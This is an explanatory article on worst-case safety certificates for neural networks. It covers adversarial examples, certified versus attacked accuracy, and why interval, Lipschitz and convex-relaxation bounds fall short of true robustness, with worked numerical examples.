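# Worst-case safety bounds for AI systems: why they fall short of actual behaviour and how far to rely on them

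## What a worst-case bound says and the three gaps around it

A worst-case safety bound is a proved limit on how badly an AI system can behave when something disturbs its input, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its conditions of use. The proof is called a certificate. Unlike a test, it covers every disturbance of a stated kind and size, including those nobody has thought to try. Researchers have been computing certificates for about ten years, mostly for image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list, and more recently for language models.

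Certificates tend to disappoint newcomers because the proved figure is often far below what the system withstands in practice, and the proved property is often much narrower than what anyone means by "safe". These two problems have different remedies. Telling them apart takes some vocabulary, which is easiest to learn from the example of an image classifier.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

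Around 2013, two research groups independently found that a tiny, deliberate change to an input can flip a classifier's answer. As Brau, Piras and colleagues recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), Biggio and colleagues treated the search for such a change as a minimisation problem. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same fragility in deep image classifiers and named the altered input an adversarial example. The original and altered pictures look identical to a person. Random noise of the same size almost never flips the answer, so ordinary testing with noisy pictures does not reveal the problem.

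A proof about these changes has to specify which ones it covers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) use "threat model" for the set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They insist on one because a claim of robustness without it is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, for example by letting the attacker replace the entire image. Here the term means only the set of disturbances that a certificate covers, such as all changes to an image below a given size.

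Most of the literature measures the size of a change in one of two ways. The maximum-per-pixel size ($\ell_\infty$) is the largest change to any single pixel, so a limit of 2/255 lets every pixel change at once, each by at most two of the 255 steps between black and white. The Euclidean size ($\ell_2$) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A radius is meaningless unless its measure is stated, because the two measures can differ a lot. Turning one pixel from black to white has size 1 in both, but shifting all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image by 1/28 of the brightness range has a Euclidean size of 1 and a per-pixel size of only about 0.036.

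Carlini and colleagues concede that neither measure is a good model of what happens to cameras or of what real attackers do. They defend the exercise by arguing that a system which fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic threats as well. That is a sound reason to look for failures, but it supports certificates much less, because a proof that a system is stable against small pixel changes does not show that it is stable against realistic threats.

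### The true radius and the certificate

Write $f(x)$ for the label that a classifier $f$ gives to an input $x$. The true radius at $x$ is the distance to the nearest input with a different label:

$$r^*(x) = \min \{\, \|x' - x\| \;:\; f(x') \neq f(x) \,\}$$

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a critique of how researchers present certificates, defines the true radius in essentially this way. (It uses an infimum where this formula has a minimum, which matters only at the boundary between labels.) A certificate at radius $r$ is a proof that $f(x') = f(x)$ for every $x'$ within distance $r$ of $x$. The certified radius is the largest $r$ for which a given method finds such a proof, so it is a lower bound on the true radius. Some methods give a statement that holds except with a small stated probability, such as 0.1%, and these statements are also called certificates.

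The program that looks for the proof is called a verifier. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or produces a counterexample. Soundness is essential, but most verifiers that scale to larger networks give up completeness, because exact verification of neural networks is computationally hard. Li, Xie and Li explain in *SoK* (2020), a survey of the field, that an incomplete verifier may return "not verified" either because the input really is unstable or because the method is too loose to prove that it is stable.

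A loose bound can fail to certify a safe input. A classifier scores each label and returns the one with the highest score. The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. The label is safe at radius $r$ if the smallest margin anywhere within $r$ is above zero. Finding that minimum exactly is hard, so an incomplete verifier computes a provable lower bound instead. Suppose the smallest margin is 0.8. If the verifier's bound is 0.5, it certifies the input. If the bound is −0.3, it is still correct, but the verifier returns "not verified" even though no permitted disturbance can change the classifier's answer.

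A model's robustness is thus independent of whether that robustness can be proved. Brau and colleagues describe the two extremes. A network trained on heavily altered pictures may be hard to fool, with no way to prove it. A linear classifier has a flat boundary between labels, so one can calculate the exact distance from any input to that boundary. If those distances are small, the classifier is easy to fool even though it is perfectly certifiable.

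A degradation bound applies the same idea to a rate or a score instead of a single label. It is a proven limit on how far a measure such as a model's accuracy or its rate of refusing harmful requests can fall when inputs, weights or conditions change by a stated amount.

### Four accuracies in a fixed order

Researchers usually report results over a whole test set. Fix one classifier, one set of labelled test images, one threat model and one radius. Ordinary accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after the best available attack has tried to alter each one within the radius. True worst-case accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and that no permitted disturbance can flip. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved as much. Then:

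certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy ≤ ordinary accuracy

Each inequality holds because one set of images is contained in another. If the verifier is sound, every certified image is truly stable. Every truly stable image survives any attack, because no permitted disturbance causes an error. Every image that survives was also classified correctly before the attack, because the permitted disturbances include zero. The ordering requires the same images, model and radius throughout, and figures from different papers often don't share them. If a certificate has an error probability, the leftmost inequality holds only up to that probability, and software faults can also break it.

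Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report three of the four figures for pairs of networks with the same architecture. They trained each teacher network on adversarial examples, without trying to make its robustness provable. They trained each student network to imitate the teacher's outputs while keeping a provable bound on the student's own error small. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet is a harder dataset with more classes.

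| Test set and per-pixel limit | Network | Ordinary | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

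The missing column is the true worst-case accuracy, which lies between 65.08% and 68.39% for the first student and between roughly zero and 72.41% for its teacher. These figures therefore don't show which network is more robust. The teacher's zero should not count heavily against it, because it means that the verifier proved none of the first ten images within a limit of 1,000 seconds. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports that certified accuracy depends on both the model's true robustness and the verifier's tightness, and that it can drop merely because the developers trained the model against one kind of bound and checked it with another.

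### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Attacked accuracy is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, and how tight the bound is depends on how strong the attack is. The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at or near the original image and repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. If a step leaves the permitted set, PGD moves the result back inside. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), runs four attacks that need no hand-tuning: two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, a search for the smallest change to the image that changes its label, and a method that uses only the model's outputs. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is still the standard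 tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) give a reason to trust PGD in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar levels of error, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients (the slopes of the error with respect to the pixels) would do significantly better, but acknowledged that there might be isolated points of much higher error that such a search would miss.

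Later evidence supports the caveat more than the conjecture. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 published models. In all but two cases it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. In one failure they analysed, a published CIFAR-10 model produced scores so large that the gradient rounded to zero at almost every pixel, so PGD had no slope to follow and appeared ineffective. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes none of the model's decisions, restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate picture of the model's weakness.

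Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned this worry into a test of the attack. They kept almost all of the defended network but replaced its last layer with a new one, trained to separate points well inside the permitted region from points on its edge. By construction, the modified network has an adversarial example for every image in the test. They then ran the original attack on this network. An attack that finds no adversarial examples there is too weak to show anything about the original network. The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks.

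Randomness can also make a model look more robust than it is. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked language models whose defences randomly alter the prompt before processing it. The defences held in over 60% of cases, but the researchers expect the true robustness to be quite low, because the attacker could add 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), enough to change what the request means. They think the random alterations make adversarial examples harder to find but leave many of them in place.

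A failed attack is some evidence of robustness, and how strong depends on how hard and how cleverly the attacker tried. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because it means that no attack works, which no list of failed attacks can prove.

### Three gaps on one invented classifier

Suppose a classifier reads handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and correctly labels a particular picture of a 3. Disturbances to the picture are measured by Euclidean size, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 1. A verifier certifies a radius of 0.4, meaning it proves that no disturbance smaller than that changes the label. The true radius is 1.0, though in practice nobody would know that. The best attack anyone has found changes the label with a disturbance of size 1.3. Random noise of size 12 or so changes the label about one time in a hundred, and smaller noise does so less often.

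The distance from 0.4 to 1.0 is the slack, the gap between a proved bound and the true worst case. Slack is a defect of the proof, so a better method might certify 0.7 or 0.95 for the same picture and the same unchanged classifier. A bound with little or no slack is tight. A bound can be tight for a class of systems, because some member of the class fails just beyond it, and still have a lot of slack for a particular system in that class. At the other extreme, a vacuous bound is true but useless, such as "the failure rate is at most 100%".

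The worst-to-typical gap, from 1.0 to 12, is the distance between the true worst case and how the system behaves in ordinary use. Its main cause is geometry, and it has nothing to do with proofs. Imagine the boundary between "3" and "not 3" as a flat wall at distance 1.0 from the picture. Only the part of a disturbance that points straight at the wall brings the picture closer to it. An attacker points the whole disturbance that way. Noise in a random direction among $d$ input dimensions points only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length at the wall, so it typically has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large to do the same damage. With 784 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is 28. Noise of size 12 typically moves the picture about 12/28, or 0.43, towards the wall or away from it, and it reaches the wall in roughly one draw in a hundred.

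Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved this $\sqrt{d}$ relation in *Robustness of classifiers* for flat boundaries and extended it to boundaries with small enough curvature. The factor is about 400 for one of the large image networks they tested. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) put the ratio at 15 or more for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, so the invented ratio of 12 is modest.

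Ordinary use is less safe than these factors suggest. Fawzi and colleagues also studied mostly random disturbances, where the attacker chooses freely only within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. The factor then shrinks to $\sqrt{d/m}$, which matched their measurements on four networks to within about 10% on average. An attacker who controls one hundredth of the dimensions needs a disturbance only ten times the worst-case size. Random testing is also poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials.

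The specification gap is the difference between the property that someone proved and what people mean by the system being safe. It does not appear on the line from 0.4 to 12. The certificate for the picture of the 3 establishes that the label stays "3" under small changes in pixel brightness. It does not cover a rotated or badly cropped picture, or establish that "3" is the right label. Somebody knows the right label for a test image, but nobody has supplied one for a new image in use. Brau and colleagues observe that a certificate for a confidently wrong answer guarantees only that the answer stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. In an extreme example from Cullen and colleagues, a classifier that returns the same label, with the same confidence, for every possible input is certified everywhere even though it is worthless.

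In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues measured a specification gap directly. They took a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% against per-pixel changes of up to 0.4 of the brightness range, which is enough to turn one digit into another. They altered images within that limit to change which digit people saw, then asked people to label the results. The classifier agreed with these labels on 60% of the images altered by an automated method and on 12% of those altered by hand, about what guessing would give. The proof was correct, but the classifier's label stayed the same, as guaranteed, on images where it should have changed. A larger certified radius would have made this problem worse by extending the guarantee to more such images.

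Better mathematics can shrink only the slack. A sharper proof can raise the certified radius from 0.4 towards the true radius of 1.0, but no further, because a certificate for 1.1 would be false. Changing the true radius takes a different classifier. Someone who cares only about random noise can ask for a guarantee about probabilities under noise, but that is a new claim, not a tighter version of the worst-case bound. The specification gap remains too, because somebody has to choose which property to prove, and a better proof can't correct a bad choice. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

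The invented classifier tolerates noise of size 12, which is 30 times its certified radius of 0.4. Slack accounts for a factor of 2.5. The remaining factor of 12 is the worst-to-typical gap, which even a perfect verifier would not reduce. The common complaint that the proof is too pessimistic by a factor of 30 wrongly counts both gaps as slack.

### The true value sits between a proof and an attack

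The figure of 2.5 is available only because the example is invented. For a real network of any size, the true radius is usually unknown. Certificates give a lower bound on it, and successful attacks give an upper bound, since the altered input an attack finds is at least as far away as the nearest one that succeeds. Li and colleagues describe the two as approaching the same goal from opposite sides. For the invented classifier, the bounds are 0.4 and 1.3, which differ by a factor of 3.25. An outside observer cannot see that slack in the proof contributes a factor of 2.5 and weakness in the attack a factor of 1.3.

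Published gaps can combine slack in the certificate with failures the attack missed. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compares certified radii with the radii at which the PGD attack succeeded, on a task built from handwritten digits, and reports that the attack radii were 3.4 times as large on average. That average covers only 82 of 100 samples, because the attack found no failure within the search limit for the other 18. PGD may have missed nearer failures, in which case 3.4 overstates the slack for the 82. The average could also be too low for the full 100, since the 18 excluded samples may be the ones on which the certificates fell furthest short.

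On a small enough network, the bracket can close almost completely. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They set the lower end of the bracket at zero and the upper end at the distance of an adversarial example found by a strong attack. They then used a complete verifier to check whether any adversarial example existed within a distance between the two. A proof that none existed raised the lower end, a counterexample lowered the upper end, and they repeated the check until the ends were within 0.001 of each other. Even on this small network, with per-pixel distance, the search finished in only 38 of 90 cases before time ran out.

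Where the verifier finished, the attack was fairly accurate, with radii that were on average about 12% from the true minimum. In many instances, though, the true radius was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's, because the search had settled in a local minimum and random restarts did not help much. The verifier also showed, as attacks alone could not, that training on adversarial examples had raised the true radius by a factor of 4.2 on the cases where it finished for both networks. The defence had therefore done more than block the attacks available at the time. Larger networks cannot be checked this way. For them, the ratio between an attack's radius and a certified one is an upper limit on the slack for that input, and the true slack may be anywhere below it.

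## How precision is lost when bounds are passed through a network

Nobody can measure how far a large network's certified radius falls below its true radius, because the true radius is unknown. In a network small enough to solve by hand, we can see which step creates the gap. The example below has one input and two hidden units, and two common methods each certify exactly half of its true radius.

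A neural network alternates between linear steps and activation steps. A linear step takes weighted sums of numbers and adds constants. An activation step then applies a nonlinear function to each result, most often the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(v) = \max(v, 0)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A verifier has to work out which outputs a whole set of inputs can produce. The exact set soon becomes too complicated to handle, so most verifiers replace it after each layer with a simpler, larger set that contains it. The proof stays sound because whatever holds throughout the larger set also holds throughout the exact set, but the larger set includes outputs that the network can never produce.

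### Interval bound propagation

The simplest such set is a lowest and a highest value for each unit. Interval bound propagation, which Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) analyse in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, carries these ranges forward one layer at a time. If the numbers entering a linear step with weights $W$ and constants $b$ have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $\delta$, the numbers leaving it have

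$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad \delta' = |W|\,\delta,$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ with every minus sign removed. ReLU then acts on the two ends of each range, so that a range from −1 to 3 becomes one from 0 to 3. At the output, the verifier checks whether the lowest possible margin is above zero. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

Take the network

$$y = 1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

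with normal input $x = 0$, and call the output safe while $y > 0$. Whatever $x$ is, one of the two units returns zero and the other returns $|x|$. So $y = 1.5 - |x|$, and the true radius is 1.5.

Now let $x$ range from $-r$ to $r$. The first unit receives $x$ and the second receives $-x$, so both inputs range from $-r$ to $r$ and both outputs from 0 to $r$. Subtracting the largest value of each output from 1.5 gives a lower bound of $1.5 - 2r$, which is positive only when $r$ is below 0.75. At $r = 1$ the bound is −0.5, which would require both units to return 1 at once. No input does this, because the first unit returns 1 only at $x = 1$ and the second only at $x = -1$. Each unit's range is exact, but the bound is calculated from the ranges alone, which leave out the fact that both units depend on the same $x$.

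The same omission loses far more precision in a wide or deep network. Suppose an input reaches an output by two routes, one multiplying it by 3 and the other by −3. The effects cancel, but interval propagation ignores the signs of the weights at each layer and adds the two effects to get 6. For a network made only of linear steps, Mao and colleagues divide the exact half-width, $|W_2 W_1|\,\delta$, by the interval one, $|W_2|\,|W_1|\,\delta$, and call the ratio the tightness. In a two-layer network with random weights and 500 hidden units, the expected tightness is 0.056, so the interval is about 18 times too wide. Tightness falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the width, and exponentially with depth. With four such layers it is at most about 0.003.

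Training does not reduce this loss of precision unless developers aim for it. On small image classifiers trained against attacks, Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.001 and 0.007 for per-pixel limits of 2/255 and 8/255. Networks trained for interval bounds reached 0.80 and 0.98 but had lower ordinary accuracy. These measurements apply to disturbances so small that no ReLU switches on or off. Tightness can differ for larger disturbances, although on a smaller network the values for small and larger disturbances agreed to within about 2%.

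### Lipschitz certificates

A second family of certificates bounds how fast the output can change instead of tracking ranges. A function's Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest possible ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input that caused it. A margin of $m$ that falls by at most $L$ per unit of distance cannot reach zero within a distance of $m/L$. For a classifier with several labels and Euclidean distance, Brau and colleagues give the radius as $m/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$, where $L$ is the constant for all the scores taken together as one output. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ allows for the top score falling while a rival rises. The example has a single score, so $m/L$ applies.

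$L$ is hard to find, so the usual shortcut is to multiply the constants of the separate layers. A linear step's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and ReLU's constant is 1. In the example, the first step turns $x$ into the pair $(x, -x)$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long. The last step adds two numbers, which stretches a pair by at most $\sqrt{2}$, when the two are equal. The product of the constants is 2, so the certified radius is $1.5/2 = 0.75$.

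The real constant is 1, because $1.5 - |x|$ never changes faster than that, and it would give the correct radius of 1.5. The first step stretches $x$ by $\sqrt{2}$, but ReLU then sets one of the two numbers to zero, which shrinks the pair by the same factor. The last step passes on the length of the remaining pair, $(|x|, 0)$ or $(0, |x|)$, unchanged. The product is twice the real constant because it is calculated as if ReLU shrank nothing and the pair then pointed in the last step's most sensitive direction.

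*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) identifies the first of these assumptions as a general weakness, because the product holds for any activation with constant 1 and makes no use of the fact that ReLU's slope stays between 0 and 1. Replacing ReLU in the example with the absolute value, which also has constant 1, gives $1.5 - 2|x|$, whose constant really is 2. The product is therefore tight for the class of networks with these weights and any activation with constant 1, but it is twice the true constant of the ReLU network. On direction, *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) notes that a single direction of greatest stretch sets each layer's constant, and a disturbance rarely follows that direction through every layer.

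In real networks the gap is much larger. For one image classifier, *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a layer product of 727, while the largest rate of change found on sampled data was 19.28. The true constant is at least 19.28 and could be higher, since the samples may have missed a steeper point, so the product is too large by a factor of at most 38.

Better estimates exist for small networks. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a bound based on semidefinite programming. In its experiments, the bound nearly matched the true constant on networks trained to read handwritten digits. No efficient method can do as well on every network if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for networks with two layers.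 *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that, for three layers, even estimating the constant to within a fixed factor is NP-hard.

An exact Lipschitz constant can also give a loose bound, because it is the score's highest rate of change over all inputs. If the score changes at a rate of 1 around a particular picture and at a rate of 50 in some distant region, the certificate for that picture is still calculated by dividing by 50. This does not loosen the bound in the worked example, where the slope is 1 everywhere.

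A small Lipschitz certificate may still be accurate. Brau and colleagues examined an ordinary classifier that had a seemingly large margin of 10.2 at one small colour photograph, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same photograph.

### Linear and triangle relaxations

Intervals fail on the example because they discard the link between a unit's output and the network's input. Linear relaxations keep part of that link. For each unit, the verifier stores straight lines that bound the output above and below as functions of the unit's input. It then works backwards from the final formula, replacing each unit with the appropriate line until only the network's inputs remain. Terms with opposite signs can cancel along the way. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović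 and colleagues, 2021) calls this procedure backsubstitution.

A ReLU whose input $v$ stays on one side of zero is already a straight line, and the verifier loses nothing. If $v$ ranges from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, the tightest line above the output joins its two ends:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v) \le \frac{u\,(v - l)}{u - l}.$$

Two lines fit below the graph of ReLU, 0 and $v$. CROWN and DeepPoly keep one of them, depending on whether $u$ or $-l$ is larger. The triangle relaxation keeps both, and together with the upper line they enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region containing the graph. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) The verifier then finds the lowest margin with a linear program, an optimisation in which every constraint is a straight-line inequality.

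In the example both units have $l = -r$ and $u = r$, so the upper lines are

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le \frac{x + r}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \le \frac{-x + r}{2}.$$

Adding the upper lines cancels $x$ and leaves $r$. The output is therefore at least $1.5 - r$, which is positive for every $r$ below 1.5, so the certified radius equals the true radius. CROWN and DeepPoly do equally well here because the bound uses only the upper lines.

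The triangle still contains impossible values, but in this network they don't affect the certificate. At $x = 0$ both units return 0, while the relaxation allows each to return $r/2$. The relaxed minimum is $1.5 - r$ at every $x$, whereas the real output gets that low only at the two ends of the interval. The certificate depends only on the lowest value over the whole interval, which is $1.5 - r$ in both cases.

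In a deeper network, a later layer may be most sensitive to the impossible values that the triangle relaxation allows in the middle of a unit's input range. The triangles also grow, because the verifier computes the input bounds $l$ and $u$ from earlier layers that it has already relaxed. If a unit's input ranges from −1 to 1, the triangle allows an output of up to 0.5 at an input of 0, where the true output is 0. If earlier slack widens that range to −2 to 2, the triangle allows an output of up to 1. Slack may even make an input that is always positive appear to cross zero, so the verifier relaxes a unit it could have treated exactly.

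Triangle bounds can be loose even for a shallow network with two inputs. The larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 1, and a network can compute it as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The triangle relaxation proves only that the result is at most 1.5, a value it allows at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, where the ReLU returns 0 but the relaxation permits 0.5. According to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023), no finite ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers has exact triangle bounds on every range of inputs, so rewriting the network cannot fix the problem. The worked example is not subject to this limit because it has one input and its graph bends only one way, and every function of that kind can be computed by some network with exact triangle bounds.

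On ordinary networks, linear bounds such as CROWN's are still a large improvement over intervals. Jovanović and colleagues applied several relaxations to one normally trained digit classifier and plotted the share of images that each certified as the perturbation radius grew. The area under CROWN's curve was 4.6 times the area under the interval curve.

### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 researchers had published many verifiers of this type. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed a limit on how far a sharper one could narrow the gap to the attacks. All the linear-programming verifiers they knew of that relax each unit separately were versions of one scheme, and none could give a better bound than the scheme's best relaxation, which for ReLU networks is the triangle. Several methods that use the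 problem's mathematical dual have the same limit.

Salman and colleagues then computed that limit exactly. Faster methods estimate each unit's range, from $l$ to $u$, but the team solved a separate linear program for each end of it, layer by layer, and then one for each rival label. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time.

The table gives some of their results, converted from error rates to accuracies, for small digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 units. The fast and best relaxations give certified accuracies. An exact verifier with a one-hour time limit gives a range that must contain the true worst-case accuracy, and PGD gives the attacked accuracy.

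| Training and per-pixel limit | Fast relaxation | Best relaxation | Exact verifier | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33–79.57% | 79.63% |
| against attacks, 0.05 | 66.91% | 76.71% | 88.62–93.89% | 93.94% |
| against attacks, 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63–83.75% | 84.14% |
| for the relaxation, 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 86.61% |

Solving the relaxation perfectly closed between 18% and 36% of the gap between the fast method and the attack. Weak attacks cannot account for the rest. In the third row, the exact verifier proved that the true worst-case accuracy is at least 65.63%, so even the best bound from this type of relaxation is at least 27 percentage points too low. In the last row, very little slack remained because the developers had trained the network to have tight bounds under this kind of relaxation.

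Certified radii showed a similar pattern. On handwritten digits, the radii found by PGD were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified ones for networks trained normally or against attacks. On small colour photographs, they were 1.5 to 2 times as large for every network. These ratios are upper limits on the slack. This part of the study used only ten images from each dataset.

### What later theorems add

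The 2019 result left open whether slack on this scale was a feature of the networks people happened to train. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) gives part of the answer by proving that some slack is unavoidable with intervals. For three points on a line, with the middle one in a different class from its neighbours, intervals cannot certify any ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, at every radius short of the halfway marks between the points. The limits are stricter for networks with one hidden layer. If nine points sit two units apart with alternating labels, some network of this kind classifies all nine robustly at a radius of only 0.5, but intervals cannot prove this for any network with one hidden layer.

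These theorems rule out exact bounds, but bounds tight enough to be useful may still be possible. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for any continuous function and any permitted error, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within that error. So for any fixed gap between the classes, some network has interval bounds tight enough to separate them. That network may be large, and ordinary training may never produce it.

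Another way past the 2019 barrier is to relax several units together. For a network that computes the larger of two numbers, a relaxation that considers the ReLU jointly with both values entering its layer gives the correct maximum of 1, where the triangle relaxation gives 1.5. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that relaxing more units together cannot, in general, remove the slack altogether.

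In one example, the early layers of a small network produce a pair of numbers $(u_1, u_2)$. The network can produce $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, but never $(1, 1)$, which lies halfway between them. Any convex region that contains the first two pairs also contains the third. The later layers compute $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, which is at least 1 for every pair the network can produce but 0 at $(1, 1)$. So even the best relaxation that treats one whole layer at a time returns a minimum no higher than 0. Multiplying the final weights by a large enough constant makes the error as large as one likes.

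Relaxing several layers together does not solve the problem unless the relaxation covers the entire network. If it covers only a fixed fraction of the layers, adding layers that copy their input can put the two halves of the example too far apart for the relaxation to link them. A computer has checked all the proofs. They show that bad networks exist for every such method, but not how much slack there is for a typical trained network. They also apply only to a convex relaxation used by itself. Splitting the problem into enough smaller cases restores exactness but takes more computation.

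### Why attention breaks the layer product

The product of layer constants fails completely for one step in transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In dot-product attention, a token's new vector is a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, apart from some linear steps. To get the weights, the network multiplies the token's vector with each of the others and converts the products into positive weights that add up to 1. Changing one token changes these weights, and how much that moves the average depends on how far apart the other tokens' vectors are.

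Suppose self-attention acts on three single-number tokens, 0, $s$ and $-s$. Its output for the first token is an average of all three, weighted in proportion to the exponential of each token's product with the first. While the first token is 0, the weights are equal and the average is 0. Raising that token slightly shifts weight from $-s$ to $s$, and the average rises at a rate of $(2s^2 + 1)/3$, which is 1 when $s$ is 1, 67 when $s$ is 10, and 6,667 when $s$ is 100. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that, in general, the rate of change grows with the variance of the other tokens, and that no finite constant exists if nothing limits the variance. A bound that multiplies the layers' constants is then infinite, so the certified radius is zero for every input, however stable the model is.

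The attention step has a finite constant if the token vectors have a maximum size, but the constant depends on that size and on the length of the text. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) derives a bound that grows with the square root of the number of tokens. On real text in BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, the measured constant grew only with the fourth root. Making a text 16 times as long therefore quadruples the worst-case bound but only doubles the typical constant. Inputs designed to be difficult did produce square-root growth, so the difference in growth rates reflects the gap between worst-case and typical inputs, and a sharper proof would not remove it. The bound may still be larger than necessary, because earlier derivations used only the sizes of the inputs and weights. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) develops a bound for image transformers that also uses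 the attention weights.

Developers can also change the architecture. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a squared distance, which gives a finite constant for inputs of any size, although their bound still grows with the length of the text. Other designs also replace layer normalisation, a rescaling step that can amplify changes without limit when the numbers in a token's vector are nearly equal. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older standard design for images. They consider these modified transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

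Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, found that holding a transformer to a small Lipschitz bound lowered its accuracy. They modified the attention step and limited every weight matrix throughout training, then combined the constants of the parts to bound the whole network. A language model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, against 39.4% for an unconstrained model. When they loosened the limits enough to match the 39.4%, the bound rose to $10^{264}$, and dividing a margin by that number gives a certificate too small to be useful.

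The largest value inside the model with this enormous bound was 160 as it processed 393,000 tokens. Values in the unconstrained model reached 148,480. Newhouse and colleagues infer that their model operates far from the worst case. But they measured it on ordinary text, so the result doesn't show whether the bound is loose or the model really is that sensitive to very rare inputs.

### Worst cases that cannot occur together

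Each of these methods discards some information to keep the calculation manageable, and stays sound by assuming the worst about what it discarded. Intervals don't record which values occur together, so the bound in the worked example assumes that both units reach their maximum at once. The layer product ignores the direction of the disturbance, so it assumes that every layer stretches the disturbance as much as possible. A convex relaxation adds points between the outputs that the network can produce, and the next layer's worst case may be at one of these added points. Each assumption may be reasonable for its own step, but the bound is loose because no single input makes all of them true.

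The errors multiply from layer to layer, so bounds get looser as networks get deeper. If a method overestimates the stretch of each layer by a factor of 1.5, its bound for a 20-layer network is more than 3,000 times too large. Keeping all the information would avoid the error, but that amounts to exact verification, which is too slow for large networks.

The amount of slack depends on the network as well as the method. Mao and colleagues note that intervals are exact for a linear network with no negative weights, since nothing in it can cancel. The layer product is exact when each layer's direction of greatest stretch feeds into that of the next. In the worked example, two units are never active together. Neither intervals nor the layer product accounts for this, so both prove only half the true radius.

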